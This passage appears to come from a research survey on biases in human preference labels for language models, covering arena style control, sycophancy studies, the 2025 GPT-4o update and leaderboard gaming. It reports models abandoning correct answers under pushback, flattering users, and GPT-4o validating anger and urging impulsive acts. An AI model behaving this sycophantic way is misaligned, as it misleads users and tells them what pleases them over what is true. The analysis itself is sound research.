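Almost every estimate shrinks as the regression includes more features. When lists are measured alone, their estimate includes the effects of everything that usually comes with them, such as headers, bold text and length. Their effect is indistinguishable from zero once the regression includes all the other features. The last column uses a somewhat smaller set of 127,092 votes, but this doesn't explain the drop for bold text, whose estimate on that set is +20.4% when the regression includes only formatting features.

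In the full regression, length adds 8.3% to the odds and variety of vocabulary adds 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary by sliding a 50-word window through the answer and averaging the share of different words in each window. Dividing the number of different words by the total would give a lower score as an answer grew, because common words recur. The windowed measure has almost no correlation with length (0.05). It may still reflect substance, since an answer full of specific terms scores higher than one that repeats generalities. Leaving out capitalized words, a rough way to exclude names, reduced the vocabulary estimate only to 13.3%.

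None of these advantages decides many votes by itself. The 11% advantage for bold text turns an even contest into about 53–47, but a model that uses a lot of bold text will have that advantage in most of its contests. Differences between models account for much of the raw pattern. When the regression did not control for which models wrote the answers, the estimates rose to 29.1% for bold text and 32.3% for vocabulary.

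Extra length helps short answers more than long ones. Among answers shorter than the median, a standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This may be because short answers often leave out something the user wanted, but it could also be that voters simply like longer answers up to a point.

Bold text mattered less in conversations with two or more user messages, which produced about 11% of the votes. With all features included, the estimate for bold text was 15.8% in single-turn conversations and 3.1% in multi-turn ones, while the estimate for vocabulary fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely on visual cues until they have seen how a model handles corrections and follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. Part of the drop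 could also come from the study counting bold phrases across all turns, since ten extra ones stand out less in a long conversation. The study also adds up length across turns, but the estimate for length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that change was not statistically significant.

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Adjusting for formatting alone barely changed the ratings overall (correlation 0.985) but moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th. Turning on style control on the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st.

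### A rule that reads only length

RSI Arena is a smaller experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a language-modeling conference and people online then compared the chatbots' answers over four days in autumn 2026. Huang and colleagues discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. They also added 102 comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters got 100 of them right.

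In the 999 comparisons where voters picked a winner and the answers differed in length, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

A judge that always picks the longer answer would therefore have an accuracy of 72% on these votes. A judge with 75% accuracy would be only three points better than this rule, which doesn't involve reading the answers, although it would be 25 points above the usual baseline of 50%. The length-only rule might not be far below the highest accuracy a judge could achieve, which is unknown because RSI Arena has only one vote per comparison.

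Splitting the votes by which answer won helps to show what a judge adds. If the longer answer wins a share *q* of the votes, then

$$\text{accuracy} = q \cdot a_{\text{long}} + (1-q)\cdot a_{\text{short}}$$

where *a_long* is the judge's accuracy on votes that the longer answer won, and *a_short* its accuracy on the rest. The next table compares the length-only rule with two invented judges at *q* = 72%.

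| Judge | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Judge A | 95% | 41% | 80% |
| Judge B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Judges A and B have the same accuracy, but A does worse than a coin flip on votes where the shorter answer won. An accuracy figure on arena votes should come with the score of a presentation-only baseline on the same votes, and ideally with separate accuracies for votes won by the shorter and the longer answer. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models that predict human preferences, partly addresses this by adjusting its test results for length and formatting, and found that length mattered more than formatting.

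The length-only baseline has to come from the same dataset as the accuracy figure. RSI Arena's chatbots varied unusually widely in length. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median answer of 61 tokens, and a fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters. On Compar:IA, the full regression classified only 64.2% of votes correctly, although it included which models had written the answers and was fitted to the same votes, so length alone could hardly do much better there.

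The 72% also does not measure how much voters like length for its own sake. Huang and colleagues fit LMSYS's style-control regression to the votes from both rounds. Before the second round, the agents had three days to improve their chatbots using the first round's votes.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
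| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the time, but the coefficient for length was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the regression, lists, bold text and the strength of the models that wrote longer answers accounted for much of that advantage. The coefficients also changed considerably between rounds, and none of them is precise because the two regressions used only 795 and 1,096 votes.

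### Bias or quality

LMSYS introduced style control by comparing two imaginary models, one that gives accurate but terse answers and one that makes more mistakes but writes long, attractive answers. If voters prefer the second model, its presentation has probably misled them, and a ranking that aims to measure substance should correct for presentation. Dubois and colleagues similarly treat length as an undesirable influence on the verdict.

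But a better answer may need more words and clearer structure. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which cues such as headings and emphasis helped people learn more from instructional material. If bold text helps a reader find the main point, a vote for the answer with more bold text may be a vote for the more helpful one, in which case style control discards useful information.

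Presentation could also act mainly as a tiebreaker. In *VisionArena* (2024), where people vote on answers about images, style control had a large effect on the ranking for captions. Voters rejected both answers less often for captions than for any other category. The paper suggests that people may choose by style when both descriptions are reasonable. If so, removing style's influence would do little harm, since the voters saw no important difference in substance.

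Voters may reward formatting where it is useful. On Compar:IA, responses with code blocks had 13.1% higher odds of winning for coding requests but 6.1% lower odds for writing requests. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study sorted requests by keywords and didn't correct these estimates for the number of comparisons.

A more direct test is to compare the rankings with benchmarks that don't rely on votes. Removing the effect of presentation should bring an arena ranking closer to measures of capability if presentation mostly misleads voters, and move it further away if presentation mostly accompanies quality. Zilinskas and colleagues calculated rank correlations with seven benchmarks covering science, mathematics, reasoning and coding.

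| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw ranking | Formatting removed | All features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

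Removing formatting lowered all seven correlations, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. The seven results are also not independent, because many models appear in several rows. Removing every feature lowered six of the seven, but again no single difference was clear. GPT-5.3, which gained most on the live leaderboard, wasn't among the models the team could match to the Epoch index. RSI Arena reports a similar result for ten chatbots, whose benchmark progress correlated at 0.73 with the raw ratings and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

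These results count against the idea that style control reveals a truer ranking of capability, but they don't show that voters are right to prefer formatted answers. Companies that build capable models might also train them to use a lot of bold text, in which case removing a real bias would lower the correlation. Conversely, good formatting could make answers more helpful to readers even if it is unrelated to a model's mathematics score. Benchmarks like these mostly check whether an answer is correct, so explaining it well adds little to the score.

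The chatbot with the 61-token answers shows how hard the two views are to separate. After its second round of training, its median answer was 508 tokens long, and its style-controlled rating had risen from 207 points below a reference model to 35 points below. Either the longer answers were better in substance, or style control missed part of the effect of length. Another chatbot gained 98 points with almost no change in length, so the extra training could improve answers without lengthening them.

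### Varying presentation with the content fixed

The regression can't settle the matter, however many votes it uses. Suppose the log-odds of winning depend on the difference in content, *s*, and on the difference in length, *z*, which has an effect *c* of its own. Longer answers also tend to have better content, so that on average *s* = *dz*. Then

$$\text{log-odds} = s + cz = (c+d)\,z$$

and the votes reveal only the sum *c* + *d*. LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 could be entirely a taste for length, entirely better content, or any mixture of the two. Including each model's strength removes the average difference in quality between models, but not the fact that a model's fuller answers may be better than its own brief ones.

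An experiment can separate the effects of content and formatting by taking one answer and randomly showing voters a plain or a formatted version. The content is then the same on average in both groups, so *d* is zero and any difference in votes comes from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomized trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues called for them again in September 2026. They predict that adding bold text and headings will change more votes in single-turn conversations than in longer ones if these features work as cues.

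Length is harder to test than formatting because extra words usually add information. An experimenter can pad an answer with repetition, but repetition is rarely what makes a good answer longer. Even a clear effect of bold text on votes would not prove bias, since the formatting might have made the answer easier to use. To find out, the experiment would also have to measure something like how well people understood the answer or how many of its errors they noticed.

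Reformatting experiments are easy to run on LLM judges. In examples from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 reversed its verdict once the losing answer had bold text or lists. Some experiments with people are similar. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts compare machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is stronger evidence of bias than arena votes, because the researchers chose the flaws. But a very short answer also lacks content, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

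*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) kept the content closer to constant by having people compare scientific texts with language models' rewrites of them. Readers tended to find the rewrites moderately clearer and more exciting, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. The models were often told to write clearly, so the readers may have been responding to a real improvement. Broukhim and colleagues compared written and spoken answers with the same wording, and people's choices still often changed with the medium.

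## Agreement, flattery and tone in what people reward

People can also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user's stated opinion, praises the user's work, or sounds certain or warm, none of which makes its content more accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied agreement and praise as sycophancy, which they define as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They asked five AI assistants factual questions and replied to each answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 then admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, even though many of the first answers were correct. The assistants also commented more favorably on poems and arguments that users said they had written or liked.

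### Agreement in preference labels

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the same tendency in human preference labels. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, more polite, better supported or closer to the user's beliefs, among other qualities. Each of the resulting 23 features was +1 if answer A had more of the quality, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. They then estimated how strongly each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices, using a regression like the one behind style control but without a strength for each model.

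Using 23 described qualities, the regression predicted 71.3% of people's choices on pairs it had not seen, nearly matching the roughly 72% reached by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Those qualities included truthfulness and relevance, so the result doesn't show that the reward model ignored substance.

With all other features tied, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, roughly the effect of one standard deviation of length in Chatbot Arena. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though authoritativeness had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The agreement feature covers more than flattery, since GPT-4 had to consider the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" together. For example, if someone asks for a vegetarian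 recipe, an answer that provides one matches their preferences better than an answer with bacon in it, without flattering them.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model scores agreement above truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a language model write a persuasive paragraph in favor of each. They compared these paragraphs with two kinds of correction, a bare one such as "I don't think that's right" and a full paragraph explaining the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

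Crowdworkers also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they were judging replies to somebody else's mistaken belief, so the experiment tested whether they could spot a persuasive but false argument more than whether they liked being agreed with. Some of the hardest items, such as "learning music helps boost your thinking", are debatable, and the team acknowledges that a few may be true.

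These mistakes lower the highest accuracy score any judge can reach, but they favor a less truthful judge only when labelers make them more often than not. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's pairs set a pleasing wrong answer against a correct one, and that labelers choose the wrong answer in 60% of those pairs. A judge that always picks the correct answer matches 40% of these labels, while one that always picks the pleasing answer matches 60%. If the two judges do equally well on all other pairs, the less truthful one scores two points higher overall. If labelers choose the wrong answer in only 40% of those pairs, the truthful judge scores two points higher.

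Sharma and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with Claude 2's reward model, drawing 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to argue for the falsehood. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the kept answers still supported the falsehood, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one. Selection still reduced sycophancy overall, and it worked better when the team began the scored conversation with a request for truthful answers. This suggests that the reward model could detect more of the falsehoods than its ordinary scores reflected.

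The reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. It increased biased feedback and the tendency to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but some sycophancy was present before this stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) traced sycophancy through 13 versions of open models, from base model to finished release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the pattern doesn't prove that preference labels are the source.

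Research on sycophancy has mostly measured how models behave rather than how people perceive that behavior. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy, and criticized the lack of research on human perception. A model that changes its answer under pressure is clearly unreliable, but the change alone doesn't show whether the user would have rewarded it.

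### Confidence and missed errors

An assertive tone can make errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

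| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in authoritative answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, yet the crowdworkers found errors in them less than a third as often. The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, but that doesn't explain why the crowdworkers overlooked so many errors in the authoritative answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 300 answers covered five styles and the researchers were checking the effect they had set out to find.

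Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings from a separate group, at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that sounding confident may raise the ratings, or good answers may sound more confident. Some of the cautious answers were plainly less useful. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead, so a low rating for that answer isn't a sign of bias.

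The overall ratings depended much more on whether an answer refused a reasonable request than on whether it contained a factual error. Preference labels can therefore fail to reflect factual errors, either because people don't notice them or because they notice them but give them little weight.

Warmth may also reduce accuracy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites a study titled *Training Language Models to Be Warm Can Reduce Accuracy and Increase Sycophancy*.

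### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on April 25, changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

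OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favor agreeable answers, and in its early assessment, OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause. Still, the people rating the answers were the ones being flattered, which makes this a closer test of flattery's appeal than Sharma and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers.

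Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's own test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed this. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

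The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had gone into training, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the result will look like an improvement in a test based on those ratings. The testers' impressions were valuable because they came from a different source.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and overlooked how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when its A/B tests look good.

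### Llama 4 Maverick in the arena

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and a model of that name took second place in Chatbot Arena. Meta's announcement credited the arena score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* after at first assuming that the ranked model was the released one. LMArena, which ran the arena by then, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). A Meta spokesperson called it a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The entry did not explicitly break the arena's rules, according to the same report.

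LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then entered the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

The gap of 30 places shows how far customizing a model for voters may move its rank. How much of the gain came from tone is unclear, because length and formatting also changed and the experimental version may have been better at conversation. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose Maverick for its arena rank would have downloaded a model that voters liked much less than the ranked one.

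### Private testing and the Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested in the arena in the weeks before the Llama 4 release. They argue that developers who test many versions and publish only the best score gain an unfair advantage. The paper discloses that several of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the arena.

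Part of the advantage is luck. Even if all the versions are equally good, random variation in the votes will put one of them on top, and its score will be too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. They were, but publishing only the higher of two noisy scores still overstates the model's strength.

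The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents and no ties, the standard error of an arena score is

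$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{3000}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high on average. Votes collected after the release would reduce the error further.

The rest of the advantage comes from real differences between versions, and more votes don't remove it. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note defending LMArena's estimate, argues that this is no problem because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer the more helpful version, but private testing will help developers find the more flattering one if voters prefer that. Private testing works like best-of-n sampling, with models in place of answers and voters as the judge.

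Developers can also train models on the data they receive from the arena. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of arena data. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, where GPT-4o judges answers to 500 difficult arena prompts, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
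| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that a model improves on one test without improving in general. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the arena. The two rankings correlate at 98.6%, but that figure may not hold for models trained specifically on arena data. MMLU scores might also have stayed unchanged because MMLU tests knowledge, which a short course of training on chats would hardly improve. The models may have become better at answering the kinds of questions people ask in the arena, which is a useful skill.

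LMArena also rejects the charge of favoritism and says that any company may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It did agree that when a developer tests more than 10 versions in parallel, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for a lucky score, but developers can still choose whichever version voters like best.

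### When tone is part of a good answer

Some users want encouragement or company, and a judge that ignored tone would serve them badly. OpenAI observed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the GPT-4o update, that a single default personality can't suit all of its 500 million weekly users. Someone who wants to talk after a bad day knows better than any outside expert whether a reply was comforting. Tone matters for practical advice too, since people may ignore a good suggestion that comes with a lecture. In such cases, a preference for the warmer answer is good evidence that it was more helpful.

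Immediate ratings are weaker evidence when the effects of an answer appear later. A user who is angry with a friend may enjoy a reply that takes their side, give it a thumbs-up, and then send a message they regret. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied such effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. For advice and companionship, an immediate rating can measure how a conversation felt, but a developer would have to ask the user again later to learn whether it helped.

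The argument for tone fails when a question has a checkable answer and the more pleasant reply gets it wrong. Sharma and colleagues' list of misconceptions includes the belief that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. A warm, confident reply that agrees with a user who believes this could do serious harm. If two replies both correct the mistake, the kinder one may well be better, so tone can reasonably decide between equally accurate answers.

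Many requests involve both facts and feelings. A frightened person who describes chest pain needs accurate instructions as well as a calm tone. Labelers could judge accuracy and tone separately, as they did with helpfulness and safety in *Safe RLHF*, as long as those judging accuracy have the time and knowledge to check it.

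## Timing, visibility and imitation in community upvotes

Arena users vote without seeing anyone else's vote. People who upvote a comment on Reddit, or an answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, can usually see its current score, and both sites tend to show popular posts first. A comment or answer can therefore collect votes because it was posted early, appears high on the page, or already has votes. When a developer turns the scores into preference pairs, these advantages affect the labels.

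These advantages harm a judge more when they correlate with features of the text. If luck alone puts the worse comment ahead in 20% of pairs, the ceiling on accuracy is 80%. A reward model could still learn from such data, because random errors largely cancel out over many pairs. But if early comments tend to be short or jokey, the errors will favor such comments, and the reward model will learn to prefer them.

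### What the posting-time rule removes

A Reddit comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. To a first approximation,

$$\text{score} = 1 + v\,q$$

where *v* is the number of people who see the comment and *q* is the average net vote per viewer. A developer who wants to know which comment people prefer is interested in *q*. Stanford's dataset requires the later comment to have the higher score so that the labels reflect *q* rather than *v*. The reasoning has two steps. If the later comment L outscored the earlier comment E, then

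$$v_L\,q_L > v_E\,q_E$$

If L also had no more viewers than E, L must have had the higher approval per viewer. This step requires *q_E* to be positive, which holds because both comments must score at least 2 to be included in the dataset. Four invented pairs illustrate the rule.

| Earlier comment | Later comment | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 viewers, 2% approval | 1,000 viewers, 3% approval | 61 vs. 31 | excluded, avoiding a wrong label |
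| 2,000 viewers, 4% approval | 1,000 viewers, 2% approval | 81 vs. 21 | excluded, losing a correct label |
| 2,000 viewers, 2% approval | 1,500 viewers, 4% approval | 41 vs. 61 | included, correct label |
| 1,000 viewers, 3% approval | 3,000 viewers, 2% approval | 31 vs. 61 | included, wrong label |

The rule removes the head start in the first row but not the problem in the last row, where the later comment had more viewers. This can happen if the later comment gets a few quick votes, rises above the earlier one and stays there while most readers arrive. The rule also doesn't correct for people who upvote a comment because its score is already high. The dataset's creators warn that their labels may therefore differ from what people would choose if they voted independently.

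The rule has a side effect too. Since the preferred comment is always the later one, a judge that could tell which comment came later would score almost 100% without evaluating either of them. Phrases such as "as others have said" would help it do so. A good test would be to run the judge on excluded pairs in which the earlier comment won by a wide margin, where a preference for late comments would lead to mistakes. (Anyone rebuilding the dataset should know that the numbered list in its documentation words the rule backwards. The introduction and the time-difference field have it the right way round.)

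Errors can also repeat, because the dataset draws on up to 50 comments per post, which could in theory produce 1,225 pairs, and a comment that got lucky early may win many of them. The creators suggest limiting the number of pairs per post and training on pairs where one score is at least twice the other. On cooking questions, a model trained on at most five such pairs per post was more accurate on most test pairs, despite having less data. But a ratio of two can rest on very few votes. Scores of 4 and 2 mean three net upvotes against one, and four upvotes divided at random between two comments would split 3–1 half the time. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor dataset, adds pairs from Stack Exchange.

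### Votes that cause votes

Researchers can test whether one vote leads to more by adding votes at random. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, did this on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing, with equal probability. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with new comments on a post that was gaining popularity. The table compares the results with those for posts and comments that received no added vote.

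| Outcome | 93,019 posts | 96,486 comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average final score after an added upvote | +11.0% | no significant change |
| Average final score after an added downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |
| Chance of reaching a score of 2,000 after an added upvote | +24.6% | little change |
| Chance of reaching a score of 2,000 after an added downvote | little change | −46.6% |

The averages depend heavily on a few very popular posts. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier report on the same posts, shows that at least half of those posts ended with a score of 2 or less. The added upvote did not change the median score, while the added downvote lowered it from 2 to 1. So an early upvote makes no difference to a typical post but helps a few posts a great deal. The report also estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote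 on what they see, which may help explain why one vote can matter so much.

The results for comments are less reliable than those for posts. If the program had assigned the 96,486 comments with equal probability, each group would have contained about 32,160, give or take a few hundred. Instead, 35,704 comments received an upvote, 31,830 a downvote and 28,952 no vote. Chance can't explain differences this large, so either the assignment was not equal or the groups lost comments at different rates. If the missing comments were unusually good or bad, the comparison could be misleading. The three groups of posts are about as equal in size as equal-probability assignment would make them.

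An added upvote may persuade readers that a post is good, or it may move the post up the page so that more people see it. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the effect on posts to visibility. They suggest that the downvote hurt comments so much because Reddit shows only the top 200 by default, so one downvote in a busy thread can hide a comment.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) came closer to isolating imitation. They also added random votes to comments, but on a smaller social news site. According to Glenski and Weninger, one added upvote significantly increased a comment's final score, while one added downvote had little effect. The site ranked comments by recency, so the extra upvotes can't have come from a higher place on the page. However, users could form friendships on the site, so the result may not carry over to Reddit, where most people are strangers.

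### Early answers and answers near the top

A higher position on the page can by itself raise an article's score a great deal. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) used a natural experiment on Hacker News, a site where users share and vote on technology articles. Stoddard compared articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether each started on the first page or a later one depended on which other articles were in the ranking at that moment. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

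Measuring such effects on Stack Exchange is harder because good answers get more votes both early and late, so an ordinary regression of later votes on early votes would attribute the influence of quality to the early votes. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to avoid this with instrumental variables, which must change an answer's early votes and position but have no other influence on its later votes. They chose how soon an answer arrived and how many answers came before it. They predicted early votes and position from these two variables alone, then estimated how later votes depended on the predicted values. If neither variable is related to quality, differences in quality no longer distort the result.

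They applied the method to three Stack Exchange sites. In one version, they counted the first 5% of votes on a question's answers as early. The table shows their causal estimates divided by the ordinary regression estimates.

| Site | Effect of early votes | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| English (language) | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| Math | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Super User (computing) | 0.44 | 1.4 |

By these estimates, early votes themselves account for roughly half of the link between early and later votes. Position matters at least as much as the ordinary regression suggests.

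Badges next to the author's name also attracted votes. A gold badge had two to three times the effect of a silver or bronze one, and it mattered about twice as much on the English site as on the Math site. A judge that reads only the answer can't see the badge, so the extra votes are noise unless people with gold badges write in a recognizable way.

Nobody can test directly whether arrival time is unrelated to quality. Experts may answer faster, so Dev and colleagues controlled for the author's reputation, which they concede is an imperfect measure of expertise. The earliest answers may also be hasty. Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024), in *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, found signs of this in 11 Reddit communities about mental health. They had GPT-4 rate about 3.2 million comments from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including relevance, empathy and practical suggestions. Comments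 posted in the first half hour were rated lower than those posted in the second, and ratings were mostly stable after the first hour. If the same is true on Stack Exchange, the instrumental-variable estimates are somewhat biased.

The early comments still collected more votes. Ye and colleagues compared the real votes with a simulation in which votes arrived at a steady rate and fell at random on the comments posted so far. Early comments had an advantage in the simulation only because they were available for longer, and the first 30% of real comments received even more votes than that advantage would give them. The team suspects that voters concentrate on the comments at the top. But readers probably don't arrive at a Reddit post at a steady rate. If most come in the first few hours, early comments would get extra votes even if every reader chose at random.

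The correlation between a comment's rank by votes and GPT-4's average rating was only 0.08. This is weak evidence against the voters' judgment, because the seven qualities rated don't include whether the advice is correct, and GPT-4's ratings may not match the preferences of people seeking help. The paper also reports that the top comment could be 39% better if GPT-4 chose it, but it measures "better" by GPT-4's own ratings, so GPT-4's choices were bound to score higher.

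Surprisingly, the top tenth of comments in the paper received lower ratings than the next tenth. This pattern disappeared when the team put comments with equal votes in random order instead of placing the earlier one first, as Reddit does. The low ratings therefore came from how Reddit breaks ties, which matters less for preference pairs because tied comments don't produce them.

### How well scores reflect preferences

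Two studies of Reddit reached different conclusions about how much these effects distort scores. Stoddard concluded that popularity reflects quality more strongly than expected. In *GuessTheKarma* (2018), Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues described Reddit scores as relatively poor predictors of preference.

In the 2015 study, an article's quality was the score it would have received if the site had shown every article to the same number of people, without displaying any votes. Stoddard estimated this by recording votes every ten minutes for about two weeks and fitting the following model:

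$$\text{votes}_{i,t} \sim \text{Poisson}\Big(\exp\big(p_{j} + q_i + \beta_{1}\,\text{age}_{i,t} + \beta_{2}\log \text{score}_{i,t}\big)\Big)$$

Here *p_j* is the effect of position *j* on the page, *q_i* is the appeal of article *i*, and the other terms account for the article's age and its displayed score. Stoddard used the fitted *q_i* to estimate the votes each article would have received with equal exposure. The rank correlation between these estimates and the articles' actual scores was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five Reddit communities.

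Stoddard also checked the method on data from MusicLab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in separate "worlds". Eight worlds ranked the songs by downloads, and a ninth showed them in random order without download counts. Using data from only the first eight, the model predicted the songs' relative popularity in the ninth very well.

*GuessTheKarma* measured preferences directly, using an online game that showed players two images from the same Reddit community and asked which they preferred and which had scored higher on Reddit. Players saw the scores only after answering. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs, and the majority's choice served as the true preference. The majority preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs. This rose to nearly 90% when one image was in the top 5% of its community and the other in the bottom half, though there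 were few such pairs.

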